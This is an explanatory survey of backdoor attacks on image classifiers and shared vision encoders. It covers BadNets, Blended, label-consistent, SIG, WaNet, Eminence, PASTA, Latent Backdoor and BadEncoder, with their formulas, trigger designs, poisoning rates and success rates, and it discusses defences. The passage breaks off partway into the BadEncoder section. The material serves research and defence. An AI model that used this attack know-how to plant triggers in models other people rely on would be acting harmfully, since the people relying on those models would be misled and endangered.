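# Backdoor Attacks on Visual Recognition Models and the Defences That Remove Them

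## What a backdoor in an image recognition model is

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule in a trained machine-learning model that makes it give an output chosen by an attacker when a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. On inputs without the trigger, the model performs as its owner expects. In image recognition, the trigger can be a small square in one corner of the picture, a faint texture spread over all of it, or a slight warping of its shapes. The attacker's output is usually one fixed label, the target class. For example, a camera system might read stop signs correctly for years but report a speed limit when someone puts a sticker with the trigger on a stop sign. The first attacks of this kind on deep neural networks, including BadNets, date from 2017. Countermeasures followed a year later, and *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, analysed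 183 papers that propose them.

### How training plants the rule

An image classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, written together as $\theta$. Given an image $x$, it computes a list of scores $f_\theta(x)$, one per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. Developers find good values for the weights from examples: $N$ training images $x_i$, each with a label $y_i$. A loss function $L$ turns the mismatch between scores and label into a number, and the training procedure adjusts the weights, over many passes through the images, so that the sum of these numbers falls:

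$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Nothing in this sum separates an honest example from a planted one. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, make the point by splitting it in two:

$$\min_\theta \left[ \sum_{\text{clean}} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j), \tilde{y}_j) \right]$$

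Here $\tilde{x}_j$ is an image containing the trigger and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its label. In the simplest attacks, the attacker has changed this label to the target class. The victim's code and loss function are standard. The network learns the real classes from the first sum and the attacker's rule from the second, and a large network has enough capacity for both.

Guo and colleagues describe an early experiment in which the attacker added 4s printed in computer fonts to a training set of handwritten digits and gave them a label of the attacker's choosing. These images made up 1.4% of the data. The trained model assigned the attacker's label to printed 4s 99.2% of the time. It classified ordinary handwritten digits correctly 97.72% of the time, compared with 97.97% for a clean model.

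That quarter of a percentage point is why a backdoor is harder to find than an ordinary error. Ordinary errors come from too little data or a weak model, and an owner can count them by testing the model on images held back from training. Those images contain no trigger, so a model with a backdoor passes the test. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Backdoor Learning* between backdoors and older data poisoning attacks, which aim to make a model worse overall. An owner can quickly detect those older attacks with a local test set.

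Adversarial examples differ from backdoors in that they don't require tampering with the model. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes them as inputs with small but deliberately worst-case changes that lead a model to a wrong answer, often with high confidence. A network may correctly name a photograph of a panda and then misname an altered copy that looks identical to a person. The attacker changes only the input, but has to work out the change for that particular model, typically by querying it many times or by using its gradients (which show how each pixel affects the output). A backdoor attacker does the work earlier, during training, and afterwards needs only to apply a known pattern, such as a sticker, which requires no further computation.

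Backdoor triggers and adversarial perturbations can be hard to tell apart. Some adversarial perturbations are universal, meaning that one fixed change fools a model on many different images, much as a trigger does. Attackers have used such perturbations as triggers because they are hard to see. The difference is then whether someone trained the model to respond to that pattern.

### Backbones, heads and ways of learning

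Most vision models have two parts. The backbone, or encoder, $\varphi$ turns an image $x$ into features, a list of numbers that summarise the image's textures, shapes and objects. A smaller prediction head $g$ turns the features into an answer, so the whole model computes $g(\varphi(x))$.

Training a good backbone takes a great many images and a lot of computing time, so developers often download one that somebody else has made. The provider's part is pre-training, on a large general collection such as ImageNet. The developer then attaches a new head and trains further on a smaller dataset for the task at hand, which is fine-tuning. In the form that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, give it, this second step is in essence

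$$\min_{\omega} \sum_{j} L_{\text{task}}\big(g_\omega(\varphi_{\theta^*}(x_j)),\, y_j\big)$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the weights that came with the backbone and $\omega$ for those of the new head. Only the head learns in this version; developers can also let some or all of the backbone's layers change. Nor does the head have to be a classifier. In object detection it predicts boxes around objects together with their labels, and in segmentation it labels individual pixels. One downloaded backbone can sit under all of these, and the Pre-trained Trojan attack exploits exactly that.

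Self-supervised learning pre-trains the backbone without labels, using a training signal that comes from the images themselves. Contrastive methods, a common type, take two altered copies of the same picture (cropped or recoloured, for example) and train the backbone to give them similar features, and to give different pictures dissimilar ones. The backbone ends up giving images of similar objects similar features, even without labels to identify the objects. This appeals to defenders because attacks that rely on changing labels cannot be used on unlabelled data.

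Semi-supervised learning uses a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. A typical method trains on the labelled images and uses the model's own predictions as provisional labels for the rest. A defender who distrusts part of a dataset can therefore drop the labels of the suspicious images and still use the images for training.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match another, the teacher. The student's loss measures how far its outputs or internal activations differ from the teacher's on the same images. Developers mostly use distillation to compress a large model into a smaller one. Li and colleagues list it among the repairs for backdoors, reasoning that it disturbs the neurons responsible for the backdoor. Unlearning trains the model to increase its loss on chosen examples until it no longer retains what it learned from them.

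### Three routes of attack

An attacker needs some control over how the model is made, and how much depends on what the victim gets from third parties. Li and colleagues divide the cases as follows.

| What the victim takes from outside | What the attacker can change | What the victim can still change |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset | The training data | The data, the training procedure, the finished model, the handling of incoming images |
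| A training service | The data and the training procedure | The finished model, the handling of incoming images |
| A finished model | The data, the procedure and the model itself | The handling of incoming images, and the model too if its weights come with it |

To poison a dataset, an attacker may only need to put altered pictures on the web and wait for someone to collect them. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker takes images from other classes, adds the trigger and relabels them as the target class. Anyone who compares the pictures with their labels can catch this, for example by spotting a frog labelled "aeroplane". A clean-label attack avoids this mismatch by altering images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels correct. It is harder to carry out because the model can learn the label from the picture's true content, which makes it less likely to rely on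 the trigger.

A hostile training service has more freedom. It can write its own loss function, and Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *BackdoorBench* that it can optimise the trigger and the weights together instead of fixing the trigger first. Only the architecture is hard for it to change, because the customer specified it and would notice.

The publisher of a finished model can do all of this and can also edit the weights directly, which leaves no poisoned images for an inspector to find. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes attacks that flip single bits of a model in memory after its owner has deployed it. Liu and colleagues consider a simpler attack that needs few resources, in which the attacker downloads a reputable public model, fine-tunes it on a limited number of poisoned images and posts the result on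 a site that resembles the original one.

Someone who runs the training or publishes the model can also use any attack that needs access only to the dataset. A repair that needs only the finished model works even for a victim who controlled the whole process from the start.

### Poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate

Three numbers recur in nearly every experiment on backdoors. The poisoning rate is the share of the training images that the attacker has altered. With $M$ altered images out of $N$,

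$$\rho = \frac{M}{N}$$

Researchers most often test poisoning rates of 1% and 5%, according to the 2025 review by Abad and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, those rates correspond to 500 and 2,500 images. A clean-label attack alters images from only one class, so the overall rate can understate how much of that class is poisoned. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 2.5%, which meant altering a quarter of the target class.

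Clean accuracy, which some papers call benign accuracy, is the share of ordinary test images that the model gets right. Write $C(x)$ for the class the model predicts and $D$ for the test set:

$$\mathrm{CA} = \frac{\#\{(x,y)\in D : C(x)=y\}}{\#D}$$

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test images that produce the attacker's output. If $T(x)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger added and $y_t$ the target class,

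$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\#\{(x,y)\in D : y\neq y_t,\ C(T(x))=y_t\}}{\#\{(x,y)\in D : y\neq y_t\}}$$

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 in each class. Suppose the target class is "aeroplane". The experimenter sets the 1,000 aeroplanes aside and adds the trigger to the other 9,000 images. If the model classifies 8,910 of them as aeroplanes, the attack success rate (ASR) is 8,910/9,000, or 99%.

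Not every paper excludes the target class from the ASR. The formula in Abbasi and colleagues counts all test images. This makes little difference when the ASR is high. In the example, the ASR would be 99.1% if the model also recognised every real aeroplane. But a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 0% by the first formula and 10% by the second, because it recognises the real aeroplanes. A reader who sees a defence reduce the ASR to 10% on a ten-class dataset needs to know which formula the paper used.

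A low ASR is also limited as evidence because it covers only one trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) took the difference between the average features of clean and triggered images as the direction in which the trigger pushes an image inside the model. They then searched for other small changes to the input that push the same way. These alternative triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time after defences had reduced the original trigger's ASR to chance level. The search uses the model's gradients and starts from knowledge of the original trigger, so the result applies to a well-informed attacker. Adversarial examples also fool clean models, so the success rate alone would not show that a backdoor had survived. That conclusion depends on the alternative triggers pushing images in the same direction as the original. Even so, a near-zero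 ASR for the known trigger is weaker evidence of a clean model than many papers on defences suggest.

### Where a defence can act

A defence can act while the model is learning, on the finished model, or on the images that arrive once it is in use.

Defences during training require control of the training process and access to the data, so they cannot help someone who has downloaded a finished model. Some filter out suspicious images before training begins. Others change the training procedure so that the model does not learn to link the trigger to the label. The defender does not need to know which images are poisoned, and the decoupled training method of Huang and colleagues does not require any images known to be clean.

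Defences on a finished model look for signs of a backdoor, or try to remove it by cutting out neurons or by fine-tuning. Removal changes the weights, so the defender needs access to them. Detection sometimes doesn't require this access, and Li and colleagues mention a few methods that reconstruct a trigger from the model's predictions alone. Most defences on a finished model also need some clean images, both to guide the repair and to check that the model still works. Few of the 32 defences catalogued by Wu and colleagues work from the weights alone, as CLP does. The number of images needed can be significant, and Huang and colleagues set aside 5% of the clean training set for their comparison with two repair methods. In their 2025 review, Abad and colleagues call access to clean training data unrealistic for models that circulate through public repositories, and suggest that defenders use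 similar images from elsewhere. Even so, nearly 60% of the defences they surveyed work on a finished model, while 33% act during training.

Defences on incoming images leave the backdoor in place and try to stop it from activating. Some only require running the model and seeing its predictions, so customers of an online service can use them without access to the weights. STRIP overlays various other pictures on a suspicious image and checks how the predictions change. They vary for an ordinary image, but a fixed trigger tends to keep them the same. ShrinkPad shrinks each image slightly so that the trigger no longer has the size and position the model learned. When Huang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, it cut the attack success rate of a small square patch from 100% to about 10% and lowered clean accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points. Against WaNet, an attack that warps the whole image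 as its trigger, the attack success rate stayed above 85% and clean accuracy fell from 94% to 75%. These defences also add processing time to every image, which a driving system may not be able to spare.

Results like these hold for attackers who do not know which defence they will face. An adaptive attack is designed with that knowledge, and Li and colleagues observe that later adaptive attacks got past almost all the defences supported by experiment rather than proof. Researchers had considered adaptive attackers at all for only about 58% of the defences in the 2025 review.

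## How BadNets and later attacks plant a trigger

BadNets is the oldest of the handful of published attacks that researchers usually test defences against, and it is still the common baseline. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who sends a network design and training images to an outside company and gets trained weights back. The customer rejects the model if its accuracy is too low on images the company has never seen. The attacking company cannot change the architecture unnoticed, so it cannot add a second network to detect the trigger. Instead, it trains the original network on poisoned images, which produces weights that both classify ordinary images accurately and respond to the trigger.

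### BadNets and the traffic signs

The attacker picks training images at random, stamps a small pattern onto a copy of each, gives the copies the target label, and trains the network on originals and copies together. Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits. Their simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary MNIST image. They trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images.

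Another version of the attack raised the label of every triggered digit by one, so that a 3 with the trigger was classified as a 4. The network still had to recognise the digit to produce the attacker's answer, and it did so for more than 99% of triggered images. In some runs, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings before the attack worked, which a hostile training company can do but someone who only supplies data cannot. Poisoned data can still be enough on its own. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated BadNets on CIFAR-10 with a standard network and standard training, and found it very effective with about 75 poisoned images out of 50,000 (0.15%).

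The better-known BadNets experiment used Faster R-CNN, an object detector that proposes regions of a picture that might contain an object and then labels each one. Gu and colleagues trained it on 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The dataset includes a box around every sign, so they knew where to paste the trigger and how large to make it, but they could not tilt it to match the sign's angle. They relabelled the altered stop signs as speed limits and trained one network for each trigger.

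| Result (%) | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, average | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues stress the first row, because a customer who checks only average accuracy would accept all three networks. The second row shows that accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by 12 points with the bomb trigger, so a customer who tested each class separately might have become suspicious.

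BadNets also reports a test with a real yellow Post-it note stuck on a stop sign. The network classified a photograph of the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a trigger pasted in digitally can carry over to a physical object, but one photograph of one sign can't show how reliably.

A second BadNets attack gave triggered signs of every class a random wrong label. The resulting network correctly classified only 1.3% of signs with the yellow square. A network without the backdoor correctly classified 82.0% of the same images, down from 90.0% without the square. Covering part of the sign therefore lowers accuracy somewhat, but the backdoor causes nearly all of the drop.

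The last experiment simulated a developer who downloads the American network and adapts it to Swedish signs, keeping the layers that extract features and retraining the rest on clean Swedish pictures. The Swedish dataset has no speed-limit class, so the attacker could no longer force that answer, only cause more mistakes. The resulting network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a Swedish network built from a clean American one. Gu and colleagues had found three groups of neurons in the last feature layer that fired only when the trigger was present. When they multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20 before releasing the American network, accuracy on Swedish signs dropped to 45.1% with the trigger and 68.3% without it.

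### The general formula and the Blended attack

A patch like the yellow square is a special case of a formula that covers many later triggers:

$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $t$ is a trigger picture of the same size, and $m$ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For a square patch, $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, so the trigger replaces the pixels it covers and leaves the others unchanged.

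The Blended attack sets $m$ to the same small value across the whole image. With $m = 0.1$, an image pixel of brightness 200 and a trigger pixel of 50 combine to give

$$0.9 \times 200 + 0.1 \times 50 = 185$$

on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker does this to every pixel of each image chosen for poisoning and changes the image's label to the target class.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack by someone much weaker than a hostile training company. The attacker is an insider on a data collection team who can slip in a few images but has seen neither the model nor the rest of the data, and who needs a trigger that colleagues will not spot. In a face recognition test with about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people, the attacker added 115 faces, each mixed with a picture of random noise at 20% strength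 and labelled as the target person.

Accuracy on clean faces was 97.82%, against 97.83% without the attack. The attack success rate rose from 1.83% when the attacker applied the pattern to a new face at 10% strength to 53.74% at 20% and 97.43% at 50%. An attacker can therefore keep the pattern faint in the training data, where someone may inspect it, and apply it more strongly later. At 20% strength, a Hello Kitty cartoon was visible like a watermark, while the noise was hard to see. But training with the cartoon at only 2% strength was enough for a success rate of 83% when the attacker applied it at 20%.

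The poisoned faces made up about 0.02% of the dataset, but that figure understates how much poisoning the attack needed. An average person in the collection had fewer than 500 frames, so 115 extra ones would make up around a fifth of the images labelled as the target.

Blending also requires the attacker to alter the whole image, which is hard to do in front of a camera, so Chen and colleagues also tried glasses as triggers, with the mask set to 1 over the glasses and 0 elsewhere. In digitally edited pictures, 57 poisoned faces gave a success rate of around 90%. Real glasses gave less predictable results. The researchers photographed five friends from five angles each and found that they had to include real photographs as well as edited ones in the training data. With sunglasses, the attack worked every time for two of the five friends after 40 poisoned images, but for the other three it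 still failed at some angles after 200.

### TrojanNN

In BadNets and Blended, the attacker chooses a pattern and the network learns it during training. TrojanNN, which Yingqi Liu and colleagues introduced in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), computes the pattern from an existing network. The attacker selects certain neurons, searches for a pattern that strongly activates them, and then fine-tunes the network so that activating them leads to the target class. Because the network already responds to the pattern, it needs less fine-tuning. Nguyen and Tran (2020) give this as the purpose of the search in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*.

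The method does little to hide the trigger from people, since nothing in it makes the pattern look natural. It also requires a great deal of control, because the attacker must have the model, alter it and get the victim to use the altered copy. Chen and colleagues argued that a trigger fitted to one model may fail on another or stop working after retraining. They gave this as a reason to prefer data poisoning but did not test it.

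### Why correct labels make the attack harder

Blending hides the trigger but leaves a wrong label on every poisoned image, which makes the attack easy to detect. Turner and colleagues hid 100 poisoned images among the 50,000 in a CIFAR-10 training set, then ranked the set by loss using a standard classifier trained on only 1,024 trusted images. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Anyone inspecting those 300 images would have seen some that were plainly mislabelled.

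A clean-label attack that only stamps the trigger on images of the target class barely works. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the class, or 1,250 images, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes.

Training corrects a network more strongly when the network gives the labelled class a low probability. With the usual loss, $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is that probability, the correction to the class's score is proportional to $1-p$. Suppose the target class is "bird" and the network is 98% sure that a stamped picture shows a bird. Then $1-p$ is 0.02, and the network learns almost nothing more from the picture, including from the stamp in its corner. If something about the picture had reduced that confidence to 10%, $1-p$ would be 0.90 and the correction would be 45 times as large. Training would then strengthen the network's reliance on whatever in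 the image helps to predict "bird". The trigger is the most dependable clue because it looks the same in every poisoned picture.

So the label-consistent attack makes the bird hard to recognise before it adds the trigger, while keeping the picture a bird to human eyes. Turner and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. One used a generative model to move the picture part of the way towards another class. The other, which worked better, used an adversarial perturbation, computed on a separate model that the attacker already has:

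$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x', y, \theta)$$

Among all images within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, the attacker looks for the image $x'$ that gives this model the highest loss on the true label $y$. Turner and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 300 for the whole image, which allows a typical change of about 5 points on the 255-point scale in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values. With 75 such images, the attack success rate was above 50% for half of the target classes.

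Two further results support this explanation. When Turner and colleagues removed the trigger from the poisoned images, the loss on them stayed high throughout training, so the network was relying on the trigger and had not learned to recognise the birds. With the trigger on, the loss was often lower than for clean images. Later defences make use of how quickly networks learn a trigger. Turner and colleagues also tried random noise in place of the adversarial perturbation, and found that a little noise strengthened the attack but a lot ruined it. When an image is nearly all noise, the trigger is the only clear feature, so the network can fit the label with just a weak link between the trigger and the target class. That link is too weak to work on a clear photograph of a dog, where the trigger has to outweigh the dog's features. The image's content therefore has to be present but hard to learn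 from, and an adversarial perturbation achieves this by adding features of a wrong class.

Developers often crop and flip training images at random, which made a trigger pattern in one corner almost useless. Repeating the pattern in all four corners solved the problem. A faint version needed at least 300 poisoned images, or 6% of the class. As with Blended, the attacker could switch to the full-strength pattern after training. Wherever the faint pattern succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength one almost always succeeded.

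The attack is much harder to notice because neither the label nor the picture looks wrong. But the attacker needs a trained model for a similar task, and success varies from class to class. Huang and colleagues note that clean-label attacks in general perform worse than attacks that change labels and sometimes fail to create a backdoor at all.

### SIG

SIG also keeps the labels correct, but it leaves the content of the images alone and makes up for that with numbers. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a faint signal to a large share of the target class. The attacker needs access to those images but no knowledge of the network. For MNIST the signal was a ramp,

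$$v(i,j) = \Delta\,\frac{j}{w}$$

where $i$ is the row, $j$ the column and $w$ the width of the image. With $\Delta = 30$, the picture gets about one grey level brighter with each column from left to right, which people do not notice against a dark background. A ramp would get lost in a photograph of a busy street, so for traffic signs they used a wave, $v(i,j) = \Delta\sin(2\pi f j/w)$, which lays faint stripes over the picture.

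The attack's success depends heavily on how much of the class the attacker alters. When the target was the digit 4, altering 20% of the 4s gave a success rate of 23%, and altering 40% gave 69%. A stronger ramp on the test images raised the 69% to 92%. Below 20%, the attack quickly became ineffective. However, if nearly every 4 in the training set carries the ramp, the network may come to depend on it and fail to recognise ordinary 4s. Turner and colleagues saw this happen with their own attack when they poisoned an entire class.

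On German traffic signs, with 20% of the target class altered, the results were weaker. Success ranged from 26% to 73% across four target signs with the faintest test signal, and from 78% to 93% with the strongest. Those averages cover only the seven classes easiest to attack, so the rate over all signs would be lower. Barni and colleagues say that keeping the labels correct requires about ten times as many poisoned images. However, their percentages refer only to the target class, and 30% of one digit is about 3% of MNIST.

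### Input-aware triggers and WaNet

All these attacks use one trigger for every image, so defenders can search for it. Neural Cleanse, for instance, looks for a single small pattern that makes the model assign any image to the same class. Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack of 2020 removes that common pattern by giving each image its own trigger. A second network, the generator $g$, produces each trigger from the image, and the attacker trains the generator and the classifier together.

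Left to itself, the generator would settle on one pattern for everything. Nguyen and Tran prevented this with an extra loss term,

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{\|x - x'\|}{\|g(x) - g(x')\|}$$

which grows when two different images $x$ and $x'$ get similar triggers. They also had to stop the classifier from reacting to any pattern that looked as if the generator had made it. For this they pasted triggers onto the wrong images and kept the correct labels. In each round of training, about 10% of the images carried their own trigger and the target label, and another 10% carried the trigger of a different image and the correct label.

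Nguyen and Tran used this idea again a few months later in *WaNet* (2021). They noted that earlier triggers all add something to the picture, and that people are much better at spotting things that don't belong than at noticing a slight bend. WaNet therefore only moves existing pixels, so the mask formula does not apply to it. The attacker draws random shifts for a coarse grid of points (4 by 4 in the experiments), smooths them into a gentle distortion of the whole picture, and applies the same distortion to every poisoned image.

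When Nguyen and Tran trained networks on such images in the ordinary way, the networks picked up a backdoor but learned small pixel-level traces of the warping process instead of the warp itself, so Neural Cleanse could detect them. To force the network to learn the exact warp, Nguyen and Tran also warped other images in slightly different ways and kept their labels correct. They poisoned 10% of the training images and used another 20% for these counter-examples. The table gives the results of both attacks. GTSRB is a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes. A wrong trigger is one made for another image or a warp other than the attacker's.

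| Attack | Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Accuracy with a wrong trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | MNIST | 99.54 | 99.54 | 95.25 |
| Input-aware | CIFAR-10 | 94.65 | 99.32 | 88.16 |
| Input-aware | GTSRB | 99.27 | 99.84 | 96.80 |
| WaNet | MNIST | 99.52 | 99.86 | 98.20 |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 94.15 | 99.55 | 93.55 |
| WaNet | GTSRB | 98.97 | 98.78 | 98.01 |

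The last column measures how precisely each network learned its trigger, and WaNet did better. On CIFAR-10, a trigger made for another image lowered the input-aware network's accuracy by more than six points, so its triggers were less specific to individual images than intended.

Nguyen and Tran's test with human inspectors only partly supports their claim that the warp is imperceptible. The inspectors misjudged 38.6% of the warped images, far more than the 8.7% of images with a patch, 2.7% with SIG's stripes and 1.4% with a blended pattern. But guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so people still recognised most of the warped images when they knew to look for something.

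Both attacks require full control of training, so the insider Chen and colleagues considered could not carry them out. With an input-aware backdoor, the attacker also has to run the generator on each new picture, so a sticker printed in advance won't work. WaNet needs only one stored warp, and it still worked nearly every time when Nguyen and Tran photographed warped images on a screen.

### New designs from 2025 and 2026

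Recent attacks on image classifiers aim to poison fewer images or to restrict the trigger's position less. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) introduces Eminence, an attack of the first kind. It uses images whose features lie in the thin region between two classes, where the network is least certain. Feng, Pu and colleagues estimate that one relabelled image from this region shifts the network's weights about ten times as much as one from the middle of a class. The label-consistent attack relies on a similar principle, that difficult images influence training most. Eminence also adds a faint trigger, optimised on the attacker's own model, that moves an image's features towards the target class.

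Feng and colleagues report that Eminence succeeds at least 90% of the time at poisoning rates of 0.01% or less, with a loss of under half a percentage point in clean accuracy, on six network architectures. On a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, 0.01% is five images. They list 7% as the lowest rate at which BadNets and Blended pass 90%. By those figures, BadNets would need 700 times as many poisoned images as Eminence. But Turner and colleagues found BadNets very effective on CIFAR-10 at 0.15%, which would make the difference about 15-fold, and Chen and colleagues got Blended past 90% by poisoning far less than 7% of their face images. Eminence still needs fewer poisoned images, but how many fewer depends heavily on how the older attacks are set up.

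Eminence optimises its trigger to move features, so the trigger may fool some networks that were never trained on a poisoned image, as a universal adversarial perturbation can. The effect of the five poisoned images is therefore only the difference between the trigger's success rate on a poisoned network and its success rate on a clean one.

*PASTA*, from April 2026, belongs to the second group and targets vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and compute how strongly each patch bears on every other. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained such a network with a trigger in one patch and found that the backdoor also responded when the trigger appeared in neighbouring patches. In convolutional networks, the older type that BadNets used, success depended much more on the trigger's exact position. The effect in transformers grew when the trigger appeared in different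 patches during training and shrank when the trigger was faint, so an attacker who makes the trigger harder to see has less freedom to move it.

PASTA eases this conflict by adjusting the trigger and the network alternately, in small steps. It also penalises visible changes and unusual effects on the network's attention, which some defences for transformers look for. Across four datasets, the attack succeeded 99.13% of the time on average, wherever the trigger was in the image. Earlier attacks on transformers rely on the trigger being in the position used in training. The attacker again has to train or fine-tune the network and then get someone to use it.

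## BadEncoder and the spread of backdoors through shared encoders

A backdoor in a pre-trained backbone can spread to unrelated systems built on it, such as a traffic-sign reader and a medical tool, whereas a backdoored classifier can harm only the people who use that classifier. Such reuse was already common in 2016. *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) examined 16,167 machine-learning projects active on GitHub that year and found that 2,220 of them, or 13.7%, used at least one of five popular pre-trained networks.

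### How a new model inherits the backdoor

Suppose an attacker has altered a backbone $\varphi$ so that any image with the trigger, $T(x)$, gets nearly the same features as a genuine picture $r$ of a stop sign. Then, for a developer's new head $g$,

$$\varphi(T(x)) \approx \varphi(r) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(\varphi(T(x))) \approx g(\varphi(r))$$

The head receives almost the same numbers in both cases, so it gives almost the same answer. This holds for nearly any head the developer might train, and the attacker does not need to know anything about the head. The attack works if the head classifies $r$ correctly, which a well-trained head usually does.

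A downstream model inherits a backdoor most reliably when the developer freezes the backbone and trains only the new layers. Freezing saves data and computing time, and Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, point out that tutorials from Google and Facebook recommended retraining only the last layer. Developers still typically freeze CLIP, OpenAI's pair of encoders for images and text, when they build it into search systems and larger vision-language models, according to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026).

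Inspecting the training data doesn't help these developers, because their own images are clean and a downloaded backbone usually comes without its publisher's training images.

### Attacks before BadEncoder

In the BadNets experiment with Swedish traffic signs, the inherited backdoor caused extra mistakes, but the attacker could not choose which wrong answer the model gave. Ji, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker that choice, but only for one particular picture. The attacker starts with the image to be misclassified, such as a photograph of a particular patient's skin, and one image from the desired class. The attacker works out which features matter most for each image, then adjusts the weights that move the first image's features towards the second's, leaving unchanged any that strongly affect the second image.

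They tried this on a network pre-trained on ImageNet, to which they added a classifier for three kinds of skin lesion. The attack succeeded for 98% of the chosen images and lowered accuracy on other lesions by 0.3 percentage points. The success rate was still about 96% after 400 or more rounds of fine-tuning the whole network. But the trigger is a single picture and its near-copies, which the attacker cannot stamp onto other images, so this is not a backdoor in the usual sense.

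Latent Backdoor, the attack that Yao and colleagues introduced, does use a pattern that works on any image. Suppose a company plans to adapt a public face-recognition network to its own staff, and an attacker wants the system to mistake other people for one employee. The attacker proceeds in five steps:

1. Retrain the public network on photographs of the employee and of other people.
2. Compute a small square pattern that gives any face features close to the employee's at an intermediate layer $k$.
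3. Adjust the weights to bring those features closer still.
4. Put back the network's original last layer, so that the employee is no longer among its labels.
5. Publish the network with advice to freeze at least the first $k$ layers.

The loss for the third step is

$$J = L(F_\theta(x), y) + \lambda\, D\big(F^{k}_\theta(T(x)),\, \mu\big)$$

where $F^{k}_\theta$ is the output of layer $k$, $\mu$ stands for the employee's typical features at that layer, and $D$ is the mean squared difference. The first term keeps the network accurate on clean faces, and the second ties the trigger to the employee's features. No label in the published network corresponds to the attack, so methods that scan the labels find nothing. The company completes the backdoor itself when it adds the employee as a class.

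Yao and colleagues tested the attack on digits, traffic signs, faces and irises, using at most 50 images of the target. The attack success rate was 96.6% for digits and 100% for the other three tasks. They describe the clean accuracy as comparable to that of a model built from a clean network, which is true of three tasks, but for faces it fell from 97.4% to 91.8%. With just one image of the target, average attack success ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces.

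The attack works only if the attacker correctly guesses which class the victim will add and the victim freezes layers as advised. The trigger also had to be tied to a late layer, because the attack's success dropped sharply at earlier ones. Of the four defences Yao and colleagues evaluated, only retraining more layers disrupted the backdoor, and it could reduce clean accuracy.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor*, removed the need to choose a target in advance. They trained a backbone together with a generator network that turns any target picture into a small patch. When the attacker puts the patch on another picture, the backbone produces features like those of the target picture. The attacker can therefore wait until the victim's product is in use and then make a patch from a picture of whichever class is useful.

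This flexibility makes the attack less reliable. On VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the patch produced the intended class 50.27% of the time. The backbone was then reused to recognise five kinds of flower.

| Backbone and training | Clean accuracy (%) | Trigger success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean backbone, new classifier only | 91.70 | 3.14 |
| Trojaned backbone, new classifier only | 91.56 | 38.15 |
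| Trojaned backbone, whole network fine-tuned | 95.24 | 18.20 |

Fine-tuning the whole network halved the trigger's success rate and improved accuracy, so a developer would have good reason to do it even without suspecting an attack. A higher learning rate, which changes the weights faster, removed the trojan but also lowered accuracy. A developer who can measure only accuracy would probably choose the lower learning rate, which leaves the trojan partly working.

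### How BadEncoder works

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) attacks encoders trained by self-supervised learning. The attacker needs only one picture of the target class, found on the web, and a collection of unlabelled images that can show almost anything, whereas Latent Backdoor needs labelled images from a task similar to the victim's. The attacker may be the encoder's original publisher or someone who republishes an altered copy.

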